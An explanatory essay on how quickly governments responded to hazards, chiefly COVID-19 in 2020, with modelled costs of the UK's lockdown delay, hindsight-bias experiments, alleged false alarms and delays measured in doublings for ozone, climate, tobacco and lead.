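On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan, China, publicly reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The UK ordered its first national lockdown 83 days later, on 23 March 2020. This was very fast compared with the responses to tobacco and leaded petrol. Britain had taken 15 years to pass its first binding measure against smoking. But the new disease, COVID-19, spread so quickly that the last week of the delay may have caused more than 20,000 deaths in England alone.

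The record is also unusually good, with dated evidence from scientists and officials for almost every day. Nearly every government received the same warnings at about the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare.

### The first three weeks

The first reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) described 44 patients, 11 severely ill, according to *From outbreak to pandemic*, a newspaper summary of the WHO's timeline. Most had been to a seafood market, but a substantial minority had not and might have caught the disease from other people. Nobody outside the laboratories yet knew what caused the disease, how easily it spread or how often it killed.

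The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of a new coronavirus by 2 January 2020, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a history by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO convened to review the response. Researchers worldwide got a sequence only on about 11 January, and the WHO published instructions for a test two days later.

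It took longer to establish that people were infecting one another. On 11 January a member of an expert group from Beijing said the spread was under control, and Wuhan's health commission reported no evidence of transmission between people, according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a traveller from Wuhan.

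On 17 January, when China had reported only a few dozen cases, researchers at Imperial College London used those exported cases to estimate that Wuhan had about 1,700. Three travellers had tested positive abroad by then. Roughly 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served about 19 million. In the ten days it might take to detect a case, about one person in 575 would therefore have left, so three cases abroad implied about 3 × 575 in the city. The estimate was rough, with a range from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was several times the official count.

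The WHO's regional office reported limited transmission between people on 19 January 2020, and China confirmed it on national television the next day. By 21 January the WHO considered such transmission "now very clear" (Channels TV, *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response*, 2021).

The Independent Panel thinks health authorities should have assumed from the start that a new respiratory disease could spread between people, until someone showed otherwise. Instead, they treated the lack of proof as mildly reassuring, much as British officials had with mad cow disease. Assuming the worst about every unexplained cluster would cause many false alarms, but the first precautions, such as isolating patients and protecting hospital staff, are inexpensive.

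### From Wuhan to the national lockdowns

China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, three days after the television announcement. By then it had reported 581 cases and 17 deaths. A WHO committee met the same week but could not agree that the outbreak was an international emergency. The committee met again a week later, and on 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, the highest alert its rules allowed. At that point there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

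By that point governments also had some idea of how dangerous the disease was. A report in *The Lancet* on 24 January described 41 of the first hospital patients in Wuhan, six of whom had died. Because it covered only people ill enough to need a hospital, it could not show the risk to an average infected person. On 10 February the Imperial group estimated that about 1 per cent of all infections were fatal, with a range of 0.5 to 4 per cent. Later evidence supported this estimate. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) used far more data and put the figure for England at the start of the epidemic at 1.00 per cent (0.85 to 1.21).

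Spread by people without symptoms remained uncertain for longer. In February about 700 of the 3,700 people on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* tested positive, and around half of them had no symptoms at the time. Some fell ill later, so it was still unclear how many infected people never had symptoms. Later reviews estimated the share at 17 to 20 per cent. Governments that checked for fever at airports were bound to miss those people and others who had not yet become ill.

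On 4 February 2020, the WHO knew of 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By the end of the month, the virus had reached 53 countries, and most governments had done little to prepare. The Independent Panel called February "a lost month", and the judge who led Britain's inquiry used the same phrase four years later, as Dawn reported.

Italy's outbreak showed that the virus had not been contained in Asia. On 21 February doctors in Codogno, a small town in Lombardy, found the virus in a man who had not been to China. Others nearby soon tested positive, which meant the virus had been spreading unnoticed for weeks. The government sealed off 11 towns on 23 February, but hospitals across Lombardy kept filling, and on 10 March it extended the lockdown to the whole country. The WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic the next day. Spain and France locked down within a week, followed by the UK on 23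 March and New Zealand on 25 March. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March but left stay-at-home orders to the states, and California issued the first on 19 March.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's public report, 31 December | Taiwan and Hong Kong announce screening of travellers, by 1 January | 1 day |
| China confirms human transmission, 20 January | Wuhan lockdown, 23 January | 3 days |
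| China confirms human transmission, 20 January | Italian national lockdown, 10 March | 50 days |
| WHO declares an emergency, 30 January | UK lockdown, 23 March | 53 days |
| First local lockdowns in Italy, 23 February | UK lockdown, 23 March | 29 days |
| Wuhan's public report, 31 December | UK lockdown, 23 March | 83 days |

Eighty-three days is a harsh measure of the delay, since an unexplained cluster of 44 patients would not have justified closing a country. The evidence probably justified buying tests and protective equipment by late January, when governments knew that the virus spread between people and could kill them. The case for closing schools and workplaces in Europe became strong only with the Italian outbreak. The British delay was about four weeks if measured from that outbreak.

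### Why the figures were always out of date

People who catch COVID-19 usually have no symptoms for about five days. In 2020, those who became seriously ill typically went into hospital about a week after symptoms began, and most deaths came three weeks or more after infection. Collecting and publishing the figures took a few more days, so the death counts ministers read reflected infections from nearly a month earlier.

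England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March. If 1 per cent of infections are fatal and death comes three weeks after infection, that death suggests about 100 people caught the virus around 13 February. One death is a very small sample, so the real number could have been much higher or lower. By 5 March, those people had infected others, who had infected still more, and almost none of them appeared in the statistics.

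Confirmed cases were a more up-to-date guide than deaths, but only where testing was widespread. Many countries at first tested mainly people who had travelled to an affected area, so they found imported cases and missed the spread at home. On 12 March the UK stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital because it had too few tests. The next day, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it became clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. New Statesman calculated that recorded cases rose almost ninefold in the 12 days before lockdown, although that figure also depends on who was tested.

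The lag also hides the effects of a government's own measures. Nine days after Italy's national lockdown began, the country's death toll reached 3,405 and passed China's (Su and Han, 2020, *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*). Most of those people had caught the virus before the lockdown. Deaths in English hospitals peaked about 16 days after Britain's lockdown began, and Knock and colleagues found that deaths in care homes peaked 13 days after that. A government that waited to see whether mild restrictions were working before trying stricter ones would lose at least two weeks each time.

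### Why some countries moved sooner

Taiwanese officials boarded planes from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December, the day of the first public report. Thailand had opened its emergency operations centre by 4 January, and Singapore set up a ministerial task force the day before its first confirmed case. All three had dealt with SARS, a related coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The Independent Panel found that the early responders were mostly countries with experience of SARS or of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

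| Country | First confirmed case | National stay-at-home order | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per million people by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | none | 0.3 |
| South Korea | 20 January | none | about 17 |
| Italy | 31 January | 10 March | about 1,200 |
| UK | 31 January | 23 March | about 1,100 |
| United States | 21 January | none (first state order 19 March) | about 1,050 |

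After SARS caught Taiwan badly prepared, the government created a central command centre for epidemics. In January 2020 the centre restricted travel from Wuhan, traced and quarantined contacts, and stopped exports of face masks to keep enough at home. It barred most visitors from mainland China in early February. Because few infected people got in and officials could follow up nearly all of them, schools and restaurants stayed open for most of the year.

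South Korea's advantage was testing. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East, starting an outbreak that infected 186 people, many of them in crowded hospitals, and killed 38. Parliament then let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to start making tests, and they approved the first on 4 February. Two weeks later a large outbreak began in a church in Daegu. Laboratories had tested about 200,000 people by 10 March, so officials could isolate infected people and trace their contacts. They did this partly with phone and bank card records, an intrusion that many countries would not have accepted.

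The United States had its first case at almost the same time. But its disease agency sent out test kits with a faulty component in early February, and regulators did not make it easy for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. By 10 March the country had tested only thousands of people. It had barred most foreign travellers from China on 2 February, but the virus was also arriving from Europe, and there were too few tests to find it. Italy had stopped flights from China even earlier, with no more success. The UK kept its borders open and on 13 March dropped its advice that travellers from the worst-affected places should isolate themselves. On 23 March, 174 countries and territories had travel restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*, but the virus was already spreading within many of them.

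Previous experience of SARS only partly explains the differences between countries. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, yet Canada was slower than Taiwan to restrict travel and test widely. New Zealand had hardly any experience of SARS but kept deaths very low with a strict seven-week lockdown. New Zealand and Taiwan are also islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all three could control arrivals more easily than Italy. The early responders may also have been lucky, since a few undetected travellers in January could have started a much larger outbreak.

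Experience with SARS explains how fast governments acted better than general preparedness does. Before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States the best prepared country in the world. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found no relation between such scores and success in containing the virus. The scores left out political leadership, trust in government and speed of response. Britain's plans were mainly for influenza and assumed that a pandemic could be slowed but not stopped, whereas officials who had lived through SARS knew that a coronavirus could be stopped.

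### What would one more week have saved?

In November 2025 the UK's public inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". The government's emergency scientific advisers first met on 22 January 2020 (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). But the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was, and poor testing hid the spread of the virus. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact and to stay at home if anyone in the household had symptoms, and a week later it made staying at home compulsory.

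The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It rejected the claim that ministers were wrong to lock down at all, because by late March the alternative was an unacceptable number of deaths. But it thought earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

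The figure of 23,000 matches the model by Knock and colleagues, which was in the Inquiry's evidence. Such estimates usually involve three steps:

1. The modellers divide a simulated population into people who can catch the virus, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. Knock's group also separated people by age and modelled care homes and hospitals.
2. They adjust the model until it reproduces the recorded deaths, hospital admissions and test results. This gives an estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects, for every day. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. Knock's group estimated that R was 2.8 at the start and 0.68 in the middle of the lockdown.
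3. They move the fall in R a week earlier, leave everything else alone and run the model again.

By the study's estimate, the first wave killed 48,600 people in England. With an earlier lockdown, the model gave 25,600 deaths, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could plausibly have saved between 10,000 and 33,000 lives. In an earlier version of the study, described in Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England*, the estimated toll fell from 36,700 to 15,700. The estimated total changed considerably between versions, but the estimate of lives saved rose only from 21,000 to 23,000.

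In May 2020, Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that starting distancing in the US on 8 March instead of 15 March would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths recorded by 3 May. They used a model of the virus's spread within and between counties. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre gave a range of 36,000 to 40,000 from two early American studies. In a model of Germany, moving distancing by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold, according to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*.

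The third step is the weakest part of these calculations, because it assumes that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. In March 2020 many stopped travelling and meeting friends before any law required it, partly because they had seen pictures of Italian hospitals. With fewer deaths in the news, they might have been less willing to obey the law, and they might also have relaxed sooner.

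Researchers also disagree about when infections in England began to fall. Knock's group concluded that only the lockdown reliably brought R below 1, but this result disappeared when other statisticians relaxed some of the model's assumptions. A rough estimate supports the critics. Deaths peaked on about 8 April, so if people who died typically did so three weeks after infection, infections would have peaked around 18 March, five days before the lockdown. The time to death varies a lot, so this date is approximate. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, which compared many regions, likewise found that the timing of the orders had only a modest effect overall on when cases and deaths peaked, though the effect was stronger in places that issued them late.

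If the critics are right, imposing the legal order earlier would not by itself have saved as many lives as the Inquiry says. But R fell because people changed their behaviour, whether in response to the law, official advice or fear, and the same change a week earlier would still have prevented many deaths. It is therefore safer to read the 23,000 figure as the effect of that whole change happening a week earlier than as the effect of the law.

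Some of those deaths might also have only been delayed, because a smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity. Knock's group estimated that without the immunity gained in the first wave, R would have been 1.05 during England's second lockdown, in November 2020, and cases would have kept growing. Postponing infections was still very valuable. By the end of the first wave, better treatment had helped to reduce the share of infections that were fatal from 1.00 to 0.79 per cent, and vaccination began in December.

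The models also leave out the harms of lockdown, such as lost schooling, isolation, delayed medical care and lost income. The Inquiry criticised all four governments for failing to examine these seriously enough, especially the effects on children and vulnerable people. This is a strong objection to justifying a lockdown only by the number of lives saved, but a weaker objection to the claim about timing. Britain locked down anyway, so starting on 16 March would have prolonged these harms by at most a week, and might have let the lockdown end sooner.

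### Were later waves and variants met faster?

Within six months, Britain again made the mistake of acting late. In September 2020 the government's scientific advisers recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but ministers chose weaker restrictions. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, when its hospitals had 10,994 COVID-19 patients, over triple the number in March, according to New Statesman. By then the government had plenty of tests and no longer lacked good information. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October to tighten its rules and imposed a two-week lockdown 18 days later. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn and avoided a national lockdown.

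The Alpha variant, which spread more easily than earlier forms of the virus, then caused a surge across southern England. Nobody knew about Alpha in September, so it is unfair to judge the circuit breaker decision by that surge. But scientists identified the variant in early December, and England did not return to a full lockdown until January. The Inquiry considered a variant like Alpha entirely foreseeable, and found that all four governments waited to act until infections had reached a critical level. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna attributes the British delay to politicians' reluctance to "cancel Christmas".

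Governments acted faster on the Delta variant in 2021. All four UK governments postponed the planned end of restrictions while more people got vaccinated. The response to Omicron was faster still. After South Africa reported the variant on 24 November 2021, the UK restricted travel from southern Africa within two days, and England announced new rules on masks and working from home within about two weeks. Krakovna also thinks governments generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, but points out that Britain and Canada imposed travel bans when the variant was already spreading in both countries.

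Acting quickly was also easier by then, because laboratories could detect the variant, most adults had received a vaccine and the public knew the rules. More than 30,000 people in the UK still died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The Inquiry thought that all four governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective.

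## How much of the measured delay is hindsight?

Anyone who judges today when the evidence of a hazard became strong enough to act on already knows the outcome, for example that CFCs damaged the ozone layer or that COVID-19 spread far beyond Wuhan. This knowledge can make the early evidence look stronger than it was, which makes the delay look longer. The choice of cases creates another problem, because nearly all of them are hazards that turned out to be real.

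### Experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes for each. One group did not learn what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with a sentence added that stated a different outcome as fact for each group, so most of these students had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

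English-speaking students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across his four events, and in every one, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

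The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant. A history of a disaster can go wrong in the same way, by picking out the warnings that came true from everything else officials were reading at the time.

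Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. He asked others to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, which is close to what a historian does, and the gap was 8.7 points.

Later research suggests that the bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If the difference is 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Attempts to repeat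 Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked whether a city should have paid for a precaution, a question closer to that of response delays. They played 76 Stanford students a recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

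Kamin and Rachlinski gave students evidence about whether a city needed an operator to guard against floods. Some heard it as a planning hearing before any flood, and 24 per cent of them would have hired the operator. The rest heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57 per cent of them held the city responsible for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made no measurable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier experiments that reduced the bias had made people state reasons why events might have turned out differently.

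The gap between 24 and 57 per cent should be treated with some caution, because the students judged alone and not as a jury, and people are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a planning meeting. The outcome can also be evidence about the earlier risk, a possibility that courts have neglected, according to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent. If a flood comes in the first winter, she should become 75 per cent confident in the higher figure and raise her overall estimate from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The city did not have that information when it made its decision, so a fair measure of its delay has to be based on what it could have known at the time.

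No experiment shows how many years hindsight adds to a measured delay. The effect should be largest where evidence built up slowly. Evidence about lead accumulated over decades, so a slightly lower standard of proof could move the start of the delay by many years, compared with days or weeks for COVID-19 in early 2020.

### Alleged false alarms

Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, a government waits ten years for better evidence on each, and 30 of the warnings prove correct. A book about warnings heeded too late would describe the 30 harmful delays but leave out the 70 times when waiting avoided a pointless expense, so it could not show whether waiting was a bad policy overall.

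The editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged cases. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

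Only four of the 88 cases passed: the swine flu vaccination of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms were real hazards. For example, an American government programme found that acid rain, which some authors had dismissed, had damaged high-altitude forests. For another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several possible harms, or the precaution involved a trade-off between two risks. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

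Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for classing some highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. In some cases, the reviewers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many.

The standard of proof is also uneven, because it is much harder to show that something is safe than that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They classed mobile phones as an open question, and it took until 2024 for a review commissioned by the World Health Organization to find no link with brain cancer. The requirement that a regulator acted also leaves out some false alarms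 that did harm. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism reduced vaccinations in Britain, but it did not count because health agencies had continued to recommend the vaccine.

The 88 cases were all alleged overreactions, and nobody has a complete list of warnings to compare them with, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The review does show that many well-known examples of overreaction are poor ones.

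### Swine flu and *The Population Bomb*

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed tens of millions. Experts believed that new strains had always led to major epidemics, and that they often appeared at a low level late in one flu season before spreading widely in the next. President Ford approved a plan to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million.

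About 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Investigators linked the vaccine to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme that December.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of false alarms. The decision in March 1976 to produce a swine flu vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew at the time. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of that cost, a 4 per cent chance of a similar pandemic would justify spending $135 million, even without counting the lives it might save.

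The decision to start injecting people is more open to criticism, because a member of the government's advisory committee objected at the time and suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. Waiting carried a serious risk of vaccinating too late, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But the committee could have weighed that risk against the risk of giving a new vaccine to a whole population.

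Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people, and world food production grew faster than the population. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a brief review of past attempts to prepare for distant threats, lists Ehrlich's campaign among actions based on "highly dubious predictions".

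The harm done by this mistake is harder to establish. In 1975–77 the Indian government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. Widespread fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich's book encouraged, helped such programmes win foreign support. But India had been trying to limit births since the 1950s, so Ehrlich's share of the responsibility is unclear and may be small.

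### Dating the evidence fairly

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Peterson, Connolley and Fleck counted scientific papers on the future climate published between 1965 and 1979. They found 44 that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that took neither position. They were testing the claim, often made by people who doubt climate science, that scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling. The totals depend on how they searched for and classified the papers, but only very large errors would reverse a ratio of 44 to 7. A count of papers measures opinion, though, and is a poor guide to how good the evidence was.

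Relying on old documents also makes it possible to date evidence more fairly. A document should count only if it was written at the time and the people who had to act could have read it. This excludes Müller's 1939 study of smoking, which few researchers outside Germany saw. It also excludes memoirs, whose writers already knew the outcome.

The record should also include the best reasons for doubt at the time, such as the falling forecasts of ozone loss between 1979 and 1984, or Fisher's theory that a gene caused both smoking and cancer. Writing these down resembles the exercise that reduced hindsight bias in experiments.

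Finally, the criterion for a start date should be fixed before looking at the outcome and should be the same for every hazard. Otherwise it is tempting to choose an early date whenever the culprit is unpopular. Three criteria, from the loosest to the strictest, give a range:

- **Early:** qualified researchers publish data or calculations that point to a serious hazard.
- **Middle:** an official or expert body reviews the evidence and accepts the hazard.
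- **Late:** new evidence answers the strongest scientific objection of the time.

The table counts from each of these dates to the start of a sustained fall in emissions, exposure or, for COVID-19, infections.

| Hazard | Early start | Middle start | Late start | Sustained fall begins | Delay from early / middle / late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1976, US Academy report | 1988, Ozone Trends Panel | about 1988 | 14 / 12 / 0 years |
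| Climate change | 1967, Manabe and Wetherald's model | 1979, Charney report | 1995, second IPCC assessment | not by 2026 | at least 59 / 47 / 31 years |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950, case-control studies | 1957, US study group | 1959, Cornfield's reply to Fisher | 1973 | 23 / 16 / 14 years |
| Lead in petrol (US) | 1965, Patterson's estimates | 1973, EPA finding | 1979, Needleman's study | about 1975 | 10 / 2 / 0 years |
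| COVID-19 (UK) | 17 January 2020, Imperial estimate | 30 January, WHO emergency | 23 February, first Italian lockdowns | about 23 March | 66 / 53 / 29 days |

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling CO₂ would warm the surface by about 2°C. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, which partly resolved the doubt in its first assessment about whether the observed warming was natural variation.

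Anyone who sets such criteria today still knows how all five cases ended. A better test would give the evidence, without names or dates, to people who do not recognise the case, but that is hard with hazards this famous. The criteria also can't separate true warnings from false ones. Swine flu, a false warning, would have met the middle criterion in March 1976, when the advisory committee accepted the threat.

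### Which delays survive?

The response to climate change has been delayed whichever date is chosen. Even by the strictest criterion, emissions have gone 31 years without a sustained fall. The response to tobacco was also delayed, by 14 years, or by 9 counting from the Surgeon General's committee in 1964. In Britain, 11 years passed between the health minister's statement to Parliament in 1954 and the first binding measure.

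About four weeks of the British delay in responding to COVID-19 remain after allowing for hindsight. The slow response in autumn 2020 is easier to criticise than the one in spring, because ministers had already lived through the first wave.

The length of the ozone delay depends on which precaution is considered. Under the rule in the flood experiment, a cheap precaution needs less evidence than an expensive one. Replacing the CFCs in spray cans was cheap, so Europe's delay in doing so is hard to excuse, even when counted from 1976. Replacing CFC refrigerants and solvents was more expensive, so it is fairer to count that delay from 1985, which removes most of the 12 years.

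The measured delay for lead shrinks the most, from just over 50 years when counted from Clark's warning to about ten when counted from Patterson's paper. But the inaction of the earlier decades can be criticised without hindsight, because the committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 also asked for research that the government then neglected.

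## Was the response slow compared with the hazard's growth?

Years are the wrong unit for comparing delays when hazards grow at very different speeds. After an expert body accepted the hazard, Britain took 53 days to respond to COVID-19, and the United States took 16 years to respond to smoking, about a hundred times as long. But COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days, while smoking in America had almost stopped growing.

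A better unit is the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a hazard doubles every T and the response comes after a delay of L, then over the delay the hazard grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. A two-week delay multiplies them by about 25, and a month's delay by about 1,000. If a hazard doubles every 15 years, a week's delay makes no noticeable difference, and a ten-year delay makes it only about 1.6 times as large.

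The three-day doubling time comes from *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how fast cases grew in European countries before governments intervened. Testing was patchy, but if laboratories find a constant share of cases, such as one in ten, recorded cases still double as fast as real ones. Hospital and intensive care admissions in Italy, which depend less on testing policy, grew at a similar rate.

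Pellis's group also found that a new restriction typically took about nine days to show up in the figures, long enough for cases to double three more times. On 13 March 2020 the UK told people with symptoms to isolate themselves, and daily confirmed cases then rose about eightfold before the growth slowed. At that speed, doubling the number of hospital beds would have delayed a shortage by three days.

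The formula assumes steady growth, so it can overstate the harm from a delay. It implies that if England had locked down a week earlier, only a fifth as many people would have been infected when lockdown began. In the model by Knock and colleagues, the earlier lockdown cut deaths by only about half, as if infections had doubled roughly once in that week instead of 2.3 times. A likely reason is that people were already avoiding one another, which slowed the growth in infections.

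Infections also fall more slowly than they rise. Knock's group estimated that each infected person infected 0.68 others during the lockdown. If people pass on the infection about six days after catching it, on average, infections halve roughly every 11 days, and it takes about 25 days of lockdown to undo one week of unchecked growth.

### Hazards that accumulate

Some hazards depend mainly on what people are doing now. Lead in city air roughly fits this description, because it settles within weeks once cars stop emitting it and the lead in people's blood falls within months, although some stays in bones and soil for much longer. Other hazards build up, so the harm depends on everything people have done so far and continues after they stop.

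CFCs build up in the air because they break down slowly. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2 per cent of one of the two main CFCs each year and 1 per cent of the other, so their molecules last about 50 and 100 years on average. If emissions added 5 per cent a year to the amount of a CFC in the air and sunlight removed 1 per cent, emissions would have to fall by four-fifths to stop the amount from rising. Halving them, as the Montreal Protocol first required for CFCs, would only slow the increase. World emissions of the two main CFCs were roughly the same in 1988 as in 1976, but the amount in the air nearly doubled between those years.

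CO₂ lasts even longer. Oceans and plants absorb about half of each year's emissions fairly quickly, but a fifth or more of the extra CO₂ is likely to remain in the air after a thousand years. If people stopped adding CO₂, the temperature would probably stay roughly level for centuries. The oceans would keep absorbing CO₂, which cools the planet, but they would also keep warming in response to past emissions, and the two effects roughly cancel. Peak warming therefore depends on the total CO₂ that people ever emit, so each year of delay raises it even if emissions are not growing.

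Damage from smoking builds up in the body. The risk of lung cancer rises with roughly the fourth power of the number of years a person has smoked, so 40 years of smoking carries about 16 times the risk of 20 years. People who quit keep much of the risk they have already built up but avoid the steep increase ahead. Among American men, the death rate from lung cancer began to fall only in about 1990, 17 years after cigarette consumption per adult began to fall steadily.

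### The five delays in doublings

The delays in the table below come from the earlier comparison and are counted from when an official or expert body recognized each hazard. The growth rates are approximate averages over each delay.

| Hazard, and the quantity that grew | Delay | Growth during the delay | Doublings | Time for harm to fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change: CO₂ above the pre-industrial level | at least 47 years | 2% a year | 1.3 so far | centuries or more |
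| Tobacco: cigarettes per US adult | 16 years | under 1% a year | 0.1 | about 17 years before men's lung cancer death rate fell |
| Ozone depletion: CFCs in the air | 12 years | 5% a year | 0.9 | about 12 years to peak chlorine and bromine over Antarctica, about 78 to ozone recovery |
| Lead: lead in US petrol | 2 years | about zero | 0 | months for blood lead; harm to children already exposed can be permanent |
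| COVID-19: UK infections | 53 days | 26% a day | up to 18 | about 16 days before hospital deaths peaked |

COVID-19 had the shortest delay in calendar time but by far the longest when measured in doublings. The figure of eighteen doublings is a rough upper estimate, because Britain had only a handful of infections in late January and growth slowed before the lockdown. COVID-19 still ranks first if the delay is counted from the first Italian lockdowns, which gives 29 days, or nearly ten doublings. Even if infections had doubled only every six days, there would have been almost five doublings in that time, several times as many as for any other hazard in the table.

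The response to climate change is slow whether the delay is measured in years or in doublings of the hazard. Tobacco has the second-slowest response in years but the fourth-slowest in doublings, because American smoking grew little after 1957. Lead has the fewest doublings, and would have only about a third of one even if the delay were counted from Patterson's 1965 paper.

The tobacco delay still did considerable harm. Americans smoked roughly half a trillion cigarettes a year throughout those 16 years, and a hazard that has stopped growing can keep killing people on the same scale. Doublings show whether a response kept up with a hazard's growth, but estimating the harm from a delay also requires knowing how large the hazard was at the start and how long its effects last. For example, ten doublings turn one infection into about 1,000, which a country might still contain, but they turn 1,000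 infections into about a million.

### Underestimating exponential growth

People are bad at imagining this kind of growth. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a puzzle about algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. They cover half the pond on day 59 but only about a thousandth of it on day 50, when someone looking at it might reasonably think there was plenty of time.

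The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people underestimate exponential growth. They gave people the start of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

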